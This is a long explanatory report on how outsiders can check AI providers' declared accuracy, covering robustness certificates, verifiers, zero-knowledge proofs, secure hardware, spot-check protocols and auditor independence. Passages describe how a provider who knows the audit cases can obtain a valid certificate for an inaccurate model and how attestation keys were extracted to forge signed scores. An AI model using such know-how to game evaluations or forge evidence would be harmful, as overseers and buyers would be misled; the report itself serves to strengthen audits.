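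The proof is based on the most damage an attacker could do by shifting the whole cloud of noisy copies. This happens when the original classifier's boundary is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. A shift of length d then lowers the probability of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ reverses Φ⁻¹. In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers it from 99% to about 91%, and a shift of 1.16 lowers it to 50%, at which point another class could win.

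The certificate is based on a sample, so it has its own margin of error. To establish a p of 0.99, the classifier has to answer A on about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. Answering A on 991 of only 1,000 copies would establish a p of only about 0.978, and the radius would shrink to 1.00. Even if all 100,000 answers were A, the radius could not exceed about 1.9 at this noise level. Up to 0.1% of attempts can produce a false certificate, so an auditor who tries to certify 10,000 images should expect up to ten false certificates.

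The choice of images usually adds more uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs as correct within a radius of 0.5, but they tested 500 photographs, so the margin of error is about 4.4 points either way. The certified share fell to 37% for a radius of 1.0 and 12% for a radius of 3.0. The classifiers for larger radii used more noise, which also reduced ordinary accuracy, from 67% for the classifier used at 0.5 to 44% for the one used at 3.0.

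The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the provider has to sell that version and pay to run the original classifier on many noisy copies of each input. With 100 noisy copies per photograph, one smoothed ImageNet classifier returned no answer 12% of the time, and with 10,000 this fell to 1%. An attacker may be able to make this happen much more often, so the provider has to specify in the written claim how missing answers count. In principle, the auditor can check a certificate using only the original classifier's answers. But checking 500 photographs requires 50 million answers, so she will normally want the weights.

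### Exact verifiers and the sizes they can handle

An exact verifier analyses the network itself and, given enough time, either proves that no permitted change to the input alters the answer or finds one that does. The best tools start with the permitted range of each input and calculate, layer by layer, limits on the network's internal values. If these limits guarantee that the right class still has the highest score, the proof is complete.

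These limits are often too wide. If x can be anything from 0 to 1, then x − x is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two x's as separate numbers gives a range from −1 to 1. Verifiers keep track of such relations where they can. If the limits are still too wide, they split the problem into cases, such as one where an internal unit is active and one where it is not, and analyse each separately. Thirty such splits can produce a billion cases, so the work may take far too long.

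Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by finding either a proof or an error. The table shows some of its results.

| Network | Parameters (learned numbers) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
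| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 of 150 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues wrote that exact methods had not been shown to work on more than moderate-sized networks, so the competition results are progress. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, though. Transformers contain operations that are hard to bound, and in some of the VGG-16 problems the attacker could change only a single pixel. Large language models typically have many billions of parameters, and no network in the competition was close to that size.

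If the verifier runs out of time on an image, that image stays undecided. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 classifiers with a perturbation limit of 2/255 and up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. For the smaller network, α,β-CROWN proved robustness on 66.0% of images and left 6.6% undecided, so robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version, it proved 60.3% and left 14.3% undecided, so robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though the verifier proved a smaller share of its images. If its provider declared a robust accuracy of 70%, an auditor could neither confirm nor refute the figure from these results.

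Verifiers are programs and can be wrong. The competition's organisers awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. They penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid example of an error. The winner had one such answer, and Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

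A high score can also be hard to interpret. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The problem setters had removed most images for which they could find an error, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably have scored just as well. An auditor can check a reported error by running the altered image through the system, but must trust the verifier when it reports a proof. Using a second verifier reduces the risk of accepting a false proof, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

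Many proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but real computers round them, and different hardware may round differently. This can change a result that is very close to the boundary between two classes. A proof also applies only to the weights the auditor examined, which a provider could have tailored to the audit.

### What a certificate for small pixel changes leaves out

The ivory seller doesn't have to keep each colour value within 8/255 of the original. He can crop the photograph, rotate it, put a sticker on the object or take another picture in worse light. Moving a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel makes no visible difference, but it can change many colour values by far more than 8 steps. A proof about small changes to each value doesn't cover such images.

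A certificate for one distance measure may not cover a change that is tiny by another. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Raising each value by one step out of 255 is an invisible change, but its ℓ2 length is 1.52, which exceeds the radius of 1.16 in the smoothing example. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius is the largest that the two class probabilities alone can justify. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing methods for regions of other shapes, but each certificate still covers only its own region.

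Verifiers can handle some physical changes if somebody describes them mathematically. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers camera movements in a room, and the best tools proved 93 of 100 cases. However, the movements were tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, and a hand-held camera moves more than that.

Checks on text have a similar gap. In the sentence problems, a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifiers check only the small network that classifies those numbers. They try to prove that the network's answer stays the same everywhere in a box that contains a set of known rewordings, but a new rewording can fall outside the box. For language models more generally, testers who adapted their attacks to the defence have often found less resistance than developers declared.

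### Wording a robustness claim

A declared robustness figure should state four things in addition to the nine elements of an ordinary accuracy claim:

- The threat model, including the distance, the limit and the kinds of change that the claim leaves out.
- The effort spent, such as the attacks used, the number of steps and restarts, and the time limit for each proof.
- What the tester knew. With Square Attack alone, which sees only the scores, one of Croce and Hein's models seemed to be 67% robust, but with all four attacks the figure was 27%.
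- The date. Better attacks can lower an upper bound at any time, whereas a correct certificate for the same model and threat model stays valid.

For the ivory filter, a claim with invented figures might read:

Release 4.1 of the filter flags 96% of a random sample of 2,000 unaltered photographs of ivory. In November 2026, an auditor who had the weights ran the standard version of AutoAttack on the sample, with changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, and the filter still flagged 71%. For 52% of the photographs, a verifier limited to 1,000 seconds per photograph proved that no change of up to that size could stop the filter from flagging them. These results do not cover cropping, rotation, objects added to the scene or new photographs.

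Robust accuracy on these photographs is therefore between 52% and 71%. Allowing for sampling error, it is between about 50% and 73% for similar photographs. The last sentence of the claim may matter most to the marketplace, because sellers will probably try cropping a photograph before they try a gradient-based attack.

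## Proving a score without handing over the model

An auditor can be surest of what she is testing if she has the model's weights, but those are usually what a provider least wants to hand over. If the provider runs the test instead, it sees her test cases, and she has to take its word for the score. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the same conflict under the EU AI Act, which requires evidence from companies whose models are trade secrets. It cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road.

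A provider can keep its model secret and still give the auditor good evidence of a score. It can supply a mathematical proof, run the test on a sealed computer that signs the result, or let the auditor recheck a small random part of its work.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short code that fixes a file without revealing it. The provider calculates it from the model's weights, m, and a secret random number, ρ:

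com = Commit(m; ρ)

Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the provider can't later produce different weights that match it. An ordinary hash also commits the provider to one file, but it doesn't include a random number, so anyone who guessed the file's contents could use the hash to confirm the guess.

A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement about the committed weights is true and reveals nothing else about them. An audit can use the two together:

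1. The provider and the auditor agree on the measure, the pass mark and the model's architecture, meaning its structure without the learned numbers. Most schemes treat the architecture as public.
2. The provider commits to the weights and sends the auditor the code.
3. The auditor sends the test cases.
4. The provider runs the model on them and returns the score, with a proof that the committed weights produce it.
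5. The auditor checks the proof, which usually takes a few seconds at most.
6. Once the model is in use, the provider proves that each answer comes from the same committed weights.

*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) described an early scheme for proving the accuracy of a small image classifier. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proposed packaging such proofs as certificates of benchmark scores for models with private weights.

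To build the proof in step 4, software first rewrites the model's calculations as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Much of this work is adding up a huge number of terms, and a method called sumcheck lets the auditor check a sum without adding it up. Suppose the provider has four secret numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that they add up to 17. It labels them h(0,0), h(0,1), h(1,0) and h(1,1), and extends h to other inputs along straight lines. This example leaves out the prime to keep the numbers small.

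1. The provider sends the line q(z) = 8 + z, which gives the sum of the first pair at z = 0 and of the second pair at z = 1. The auditor checks that 8 + 9 = 17.
2. She picks a random number, say 10. The provider now has to show that h(10,0) + h(10,1) = q(10) = 18.
3. It sends the line h(10,z) = −7 + 32z. She checks that −7 + 25 = 18 and picks another random number, say 4.
4. The provider uses its commitment to prove the one remaining value, h(10,4) = 121.

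If the provider had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines share at most one point, and with numbers up to 256 bits long, the auditor's random choice will almost certainly miss that point. The provider must then defend another false claim, and this continues until the last step, where the auditor uses the commitment to detect the false claim. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For operations that are hard to express as sums and products, such as exponentials, the provider proves that every input-output pair appears in a public table.

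These systems generally prove results for a copy of the model with rounded weights. If the provider sells the unrounded version, that version's accuracy may differ slightly, so the written claim should specify which version the proof covers.

### What the proofs cost

Making a proof takes far longer than running the model. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a machine with 192 processor cores. The model took 0.095 seconds to produce a response, while an existing system called zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove it for 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long. The proof also needed 240 gigabytes of memory, which rose to 532 gigabytes for 256 tokens. The paper's own method splits the proof into parts that run side by side, and was up to 6.84 times as fast.

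*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips are designed for fast arithmetic on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, whereas many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The provider also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. The table combines that paper's list of reported speeds with results from *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The hardware and security levels differ, so the comparison is rough.

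| System | Model | What it proves | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | Main operations in one pass over 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | The same | 41 to 59 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | A whole generated answer | 174 tokens a minute |
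| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | A whole generated answer | 86 tokens a minute |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | Generated text | 53 tokens a second |

A multiple-choice question needs only one pass through the model. At 131 seconds each, 10,000 questions would take 15 days on one graphics processor (GPU), plus about half an hour to commit to the weights. That is tolerable for an audit, especially as the provider can divide the work among many GPUs. But Liang and colleagues got their times by adding up separate measurements on artificial numbers, so a complete proof could take longer.

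Proving every answer in daily use is much harder. At DeepProve's speed on a single machine, a 500-token answer from GPT-2 would take nearly three minutes, although spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. The figure from the company Attestable is about 18 times DeepProve's single-machine speed, on a model 250 times as large. If ordinary services can match it, proving each answer becomes practical for mid-sized models. But *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, found in September 2026 that none of the four vendors it examined sold such proofs, and it judged that proofs for the largest models needed further research.

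Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs suit occasional audits, and that sampling takes less computation for a busy service. The provider can commit to all its answers before a random few are chosen for it to prove. If 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, 29 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching the substitution. An honest provider would pass with any settings that matched the ones it committed to, which avoids the false accusations that statistical tests for substitution can produce.

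Checking each answer can also require less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and reveals a small part of them for checking. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof for the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 took 388 seconds. However, the auditor gets a weaker, statistical guarantee, and the provider has to reveal some of the weights.

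### Tests inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter what runs there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to let a provider and an auditor who don't trust each other run a test together:

1. The environment starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a report, called an attestation, that identifies the software and the key.
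2. The provider and the auditor check the signature. The provider then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and cases.
3. The environment decrypts everything, runs the test and releases only the final score.
4. The hardware signs the score together with hashes of the model, the code and the cases, and the environment publishes the record in a public log.
5. Customers later use the model inside a similar environment, which refuses to run it unless its hash matches the log.

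Here the provider never sees the test cases, so the auditor can reuse them. In the proof-based audit above, the provider has to see them to run the model.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's secure environments could not use GPUs, so the model ran at 1.84 tokens a second instead of 202 and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The researchers also had to compress the model, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Under their protocol, a provider can audit a compressed model and sell the full one, so a buyer should check which version produced the signed score.

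Newer hardware has removed most of the slowdown. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Nvidia's secure GPUs slow an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs, so a provider can spread a large model across several GPUs.

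The main weakness of a signed score is that anyone who obtains the signing key can forge one. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted such keys from fully updated Intel machines, using physical access and equipment that cost less than $1,000. They could then sign false attestations, and they ran AI workloads with no protection while passing Nvidia's checks. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' defenses. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in AMD's version that can be exploited without physical access. A dishonest cloud company could use it to read protected memory and forge attestations.

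An auditor therefore shouldn't accept a signed score from a machine in the provider's own building. A data centre that neither party controls is safer, although both then have to trust its operator. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several makers. A forger would have to break every system to fake a consistent result, but breaking just one could leak the model or the test cases.

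### Spot-checking the provider's own evaluation

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study audits in which the provider does most of the evaluation. The auditor chooses g, the gap between the errors she will tolerate and the errors she has to catch. If she will accept only the declared figure itself, g is the smallest overstatement she needs to detect. With plain sampling, the number of cases she has to evaluate grows as 1/g², so halving the gap quadruples her work. A simple protocol reduces this to 1/g:

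1. She collects a number of fresh cases proportional to 1/g² and sends them to the provider.
2. The provider runs the model on all of them and reports which answers were right.
3. She checks that the reported share of right answers is close to the declared accuracy.
4. She picks a number of cases proportional to 1/g at random, evaluates them herself and compares the results.

Suppose the provider declares 98% and the true accuracy is 97%. To support the declared figure, the provider must report about 1% of the cases falsely. Each check has a 1% chance of finding one of these, so by the rule of three, 300 checks will find at least one about 95% of the time. The ordinary acceptance plan needed about 2,600 cases to separate 98% from 97%. For a gap of three points, about 100 checks are enough, compared with 386 cases under the ordinary plan. Couteau and colleagues proved that, for a gap of g,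 every protocol requires at least 1/g checks by the auditor, apart from constant factors, and that the two parties together always need about 1/g² evaluations.

The auditor still has to collect about 1/g² cases if they come from real life, and the paper proves that no amount of interaction can avoid this. For the melanoma detector, she would need thousands of photographs but would have to establish the right answer herself for only a few hundred moles. If the cases come from a public generator, the number she needs also falls to about 1/g. Both parties can derive the cases from an unpredictable random number, such as a lottery result, drawn after the provider has fixed the model. The provider then evaluates the model once, and any number of auditors can check the results. Their conclusions apply to artificial cases, however, and the protocol does not establish that these resemble real ones.

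The two parties may also honestly disagree about some right answers. If κ is their average disagreement, the protocol works only when the gap g is more than twice κ, and the number of checks the auditor needs scales as g/(g − 2κ)². With a gap of three points and disagreement on 1% of cases, she needs about nine times as many checks as with no disagreement. If they disagree on 1.5%, this protocol can't detect a three-point gap.

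The guarantee depends on the provider not changing the model after seeing the cases. A commitment can enforce this if the provider also proves that its answers come from the committed weights.

### Two competing providers

An auditor can do even less checking if two rivals monitor each other. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) considers an auditor who must choose the more accurate of two models with help from two competing parties, at least one of them honest. Its motivating example is models that predict how proteins interact, where finding a single right answer can require an expensive laboratory experiment.

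In the simplest version, the auditor sends both parties the same sample of cases, and each party reports the two models' answers and the right answers. If the reports agree, they are correct, because one party is honest. If they differ, the auditor checks one disputed value herself, which takes one experiment instead of thousands. The party that got it wrong is dishonest, so she can use all of the other party's values. An earlier method, which used a single untrusted helper, required the auditor to obtain about 1/g right answers herself.

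A more elaborate version can choose between two extremely accurate models. If one is wrong on one case in a million and the other on two, an ordinary sample would rarely contain any errors. The auditor instead samples only from the cases on which the models disagree, which the rival parties help her find without being able to bias the selection. With high probability, the model she picks has an error rate no more than 1 + ε times that of the better one, for an ε she chooses. However, the honest party may have to do an infeasible amount of work, which grows exponentially with the size of the inputs, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this.

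Refereed learning would suit a dispute between two companies that each claim to have the more accurate model. A buyer would learn which model to prefer, but not whether either one reaches its declared accuracy. The approach would fail if the companies colluded or both relied on the same faulty labels.

### A valid proof of a misleading score

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider who knows the audit cases in advance can obtain a valid certificate for a model that is right on more than 99% of those cases but less than 30% of fresh cases from the same distribution. Knowing only some of the audit cases can be enough. The cryptography works as designed, but it proves the score only on one fixed set of cases, and buyers want to know how the model performs on all the others.

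Proving that the same model is in use doesn't help, because that model is itself inaccurate. Volkswagen's cars would have passed such a check, since they carried the same software in the laboratory and on the road. Luck and colleagues found that proving the training procedure was executed correctly doesn't solve the problem either, and that the statistical comparisons they tried between training and audit data failed to reveal it. They give the example of an insurer that profits from refusing claims and so has a reason to certify a model that looks accurate but wrongly refuses many claims.

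Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly exposed. Three were exposed as described. The other three, all for certifying accuracy, did not specify when the provider sees the test cases but allowed public datasets, which would expose them. Most of the experiments used decision trees, a simple kind of model, on tables of personal and financial data. The results for neural networks are preliminary, so a difference as large as 99% versus 30% may not be possible with a large language model, but the logical gap in the certificate is the same for any kind of model.

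The auditor can remedy this by drawing a fresh random sample only after the provider has committed, so that the test data is independent of the model and its training data. The ordinary guarantee for a frozen system then applies. Let t be the declared error rate, n the number of cases and δ a margin. If the model passes when its observed error rate is at most t + δ, then 2e^(−2nδ²) is an upper bound on both the chance of failing a model whose true error rate is at most t and the chance of passing one whose true error rate exceeds t + 2δ.

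| Cases | Margin δ | Pass mark for a declared 98% | True accuracy that a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 points | 96% | At least 94% |
| 40,000 | 1 point | 97% | At least 96% |

Both risks are below 0.1% in each row. Because the formula holds for any accuracy, it gives more cases than a very accurate model needs. An acceptance plan could distinguish 98% accuracy from 97% with 10,000 cases and the same risks. Even with cryptography, the auditor still has to find fresh cases and establish the right answers, whichever method sets the number of cases.

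If a provider proves that its committed model got 9,800 of 10,000 fresh cases right, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from 97.7% to 98.3%, just as it would if the auditor had run the model on her own computer. The proof lets her get that result without seeing the weights, and lets a hospital confirm later that it is using the same model. How well the figure applies to the hospital's patients still depends on how closely the 10,000 cases resemble them.

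## Who does the auditing, who pays and what follows

Cryptography can make a score trustworthy without exposing the model, but someone has to require the check and choose and pay the auditor. EU law settles some of these questions for high-risk systems. In the United States, companies mostly decide whether to have their figures checked, and the authorities act after a company makes a misleading claim.

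### Notified bodies and self-assessment

Before a provider sells a high-risk AI system in the EU, it has to complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the AI Act. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, describe two routes. In the first, called internal control, the provider checks its own quality system and documentation. In the second, a notified body checks them. This is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess products. Article 43 of the Act determines which route applies:

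| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Exam scoring, recruitment, credit rating and most other uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Normally a notified body, under the product's own law |

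A company that sells software for sorting CVs can therefore declare an accuracy figure that no outsider has checked. The melanoma detector would get an outside assessment, because AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires one. If the delayed standards are not ready by December 2027, providers of face recognition will have to use a notified body unless the Commission issues its own specifications.

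Even a notified body doesn't have to repeat the provider's accuracy test. Under Annex VII it examines the documentation and can ask for more evidence. It has to run its own tests only if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, and it can get access to the trained model only after other ways of checking have failed. A certificate may therefore be based entirely on the provider's own measurement.

The assessor also needs to know what to look for. Buscemi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements into a list of tests and of controls such as audit trails. For Article 15, the only entry under "accuracy and uncertainty" is a review of whether the system's confidence scores match its performance. A detector that gives everyone the same 0.2% chance of melanoma could pass this calibration check, so an assessor who uses the list should also count the system's right and wrong answers.

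After a system goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it. They can demand its documentation, training data and test data, and they can ask for the source code if audits and tests based on these were not enough. General product law also lets them buy samples under a cover identity. They can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, and breaches of the provider's duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But an authority will test only some of the systems on the market, and it can't enforce the accuracy requirements before they take effect.

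### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading American AI companies signed an accord that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep the models from hacking into other systems.
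2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also have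 until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. None of the five dated commitments requires the companies to publish the auditor's findings.

The third layer covers only the controls and monitoring, so checking declared accuracy isn't part of the auditors' task. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the aim more broadly, as giving customers confidence "that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). But a company with excellent safeguards could pass while advertising a benchmark score that is 15 points too high. If a company's controls depend on a measured score, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes, the auditor might also have reason to check how the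 company measured it.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for an examination of a system's outcomes and "assurance" for one that also covers the processes behind them. Checking a declared figure is an audit in this sense, but the accord's "auditors" will mainly examine processes.

### Advertising law acts afterwards

In the United States, advertising law covers the declared accuracy of most AI products. It requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, but normally nobody outside the company examines that basis until a regulator investigates or a competitor sues. The FTC acted against Workado, and Texas against Pieces Technologies, only when customers were already using the products.

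Advertising law applies to any figure from any seller and requires little of an honest company beyond keeping its test records. It is less useful to a buyer who wants the true figure, and neither settlement established how accurate the product was.

### When the audited company pays

A provider that wants a third-party check usually chooses the auditor, pays her and controls her access to the system. She may fear losing the next contract if her report is harsh. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* gives the example of evaluators who worry about losing access to a company's models if they speak out. Working without a fee would not remove that worry, because the company would still control their access.

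The conflict can affect the method without anyone falsifying a result. The audits that SoundThinking commissioned of ShotSpotter, for example, relied on the company's own conclusions about reported errors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the examples of an auditor who agrees to a scope that leaves out the major risks and one who helped design the controls she is assessing. Desai also notes that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor or what makes one independent. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the wording of the third layer supports her point.

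Publishing only the best of several audits helps a provider even if every auditor is honest. Under the 386-case acceptance plan for a declared 98%, a provider that commissions three audits on separate samples and publishes only a pass has these chances:

| True accuracy | Chance of passing one audit | Chance of at least one pass in three |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 62% | 95% |
| 96% | 23% | 54% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% |

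The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on tests by the companies themselves or by testers they selected. That would be too strong for accuracy claims, because university researchers tested the Epic sepsis model and the legal research tools without being selected by Epic or LexisNexis. But those researchers acted out of their own interest, and nobody has a duty to test the next product.

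### Accreditation

Accreditation is the most established remedy. An accreditation body examines an auditor's staff, methods and records, and approves her for a named list of activities. Three international standards are especially relevant:

| Standard | Who can be accredited under it | What it means for a declared figure |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The closest fit. It requires impartiality, valid methods and attention to measurement uncertainty |
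| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products | They decide whether a product meets set requirements, which may include a measured accuracy |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | They check how a company manages its AI, against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001 |

A provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has shown that it has suitable processes, not that its detector finds 90% of melanomas. The buyer also has to read the scope of the testing laboratory's accreditation, because a laboratory accredited to test the electrical safety of medical devices may have no experience of testing image classifiers.

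Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, call AI assurance an "emerging field". Audit firms are keen to develop it and have a commercial interest in doing so. EY's *AI assessments* (2025), produced with two accountancy bodies, promotes assessments as a way to make companies' governance of AI more robust. Desai welcomes a new service from the American accountants' institute and a certification company, which combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents every quarter.

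Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors and require the others to disclose conflicts. It doesn't change who hires them.

### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Because companies would no longer choose their own auditors, auditors could not win business by being lenient.

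An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good evidence that such a system can work. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was often above. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues instead had some factories audited by randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the measurements. The reports became much more truthful, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, the result can't show that random assignment would have worked without the rechecks. An AI clearinghouse should therefore have a second auditor repeat a random share of the tests.

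The proposal has two weaknesses. First, its fees are opt-in, so providers who expect a bad result could stay out, as companies did in the retinal screening tests. Second, the clearinghouse could be exposed to political pressure. The Federation argues for private auditors under public oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have, in its view, weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also need direct government oversight, so political pressure could affect it in the same way. The Federation's comparison with company accounts supports only part of its plan, because an independent board supervises the auditors of American public companies but each company selects and pays its own auditor.

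### Publication and liability

Publication makes a failed audit harder to hide if the auditor registers every audit before it begins. The criteria need to be public too. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised a separate White House testing scheme in August because it would not disclose the criteria or who the evaluators were, so outsiders would have to take the government's and the companies' word for the results.

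The EU will require providers of most Annex III systems to register them in a public database and include the instructions for use, which contain the declared accuracy. Providers of policing and migration systems do not have to publish the instructions. Researchers will be able to find the published figures without buying the products, but they will still need access to the systems to check them.

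The threat of a lawsuit could also make auditors more careful. An auditor's contract is normally with the provider, so it may be hard for a patient or hospital that relied on the report to claim damages. This difficulty arose with PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed the company's quality system. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to inspect without warning or to test devices itself, though it must act on signs that something is wrong. The court left liability towards patients to national law, and in 2021 a French appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable to some of them.

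A wrong verdict in an accuracy audit doesn't prove the auditor was careless. Under the acceptance plan above, even a perfectly careful auditor will pass one in 20 of the systems that are only 95% accurate. A court would have to judge whether the auditor followed a sound method, and would need a detailed report to do so. Strict liability for wrong verdicts would probably lead auditors to test much narrower claims or stop offering audits.

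### Objections and replies

Critics of compulsory audits often argue that the methods are immature. NTIA's *Independent evaluations*, a 2024 US government report, found that companies' internal evaluations were then more mature than independent ones, and warned that pressure to open up to outsiders might discourage companies from examining themselves rigorously. But it concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports continuing doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

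The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it also says that evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend are "notoriously difficult" to build.

The objection that audit methods are immature is stronger for some claims than for others. If a company says that its model is "safe", experts may disagree about what to measure. If it says that its detector finds 90% of melanomas, an auditor can use sampling methods that are much older than AI, and the hard part is establishing which cases are melanomas. Audits should therefore start with narrow, measurable claims, and the immaturity of the methods is a poor reason to exempt accuracy figures.

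The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns in a companion article that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, so an employer can comply without learning whether the tool picks good employees. If a rejected applicant takes the audit as evidence that the tool judged her correctly, the audit has protected the employer to her detriment.

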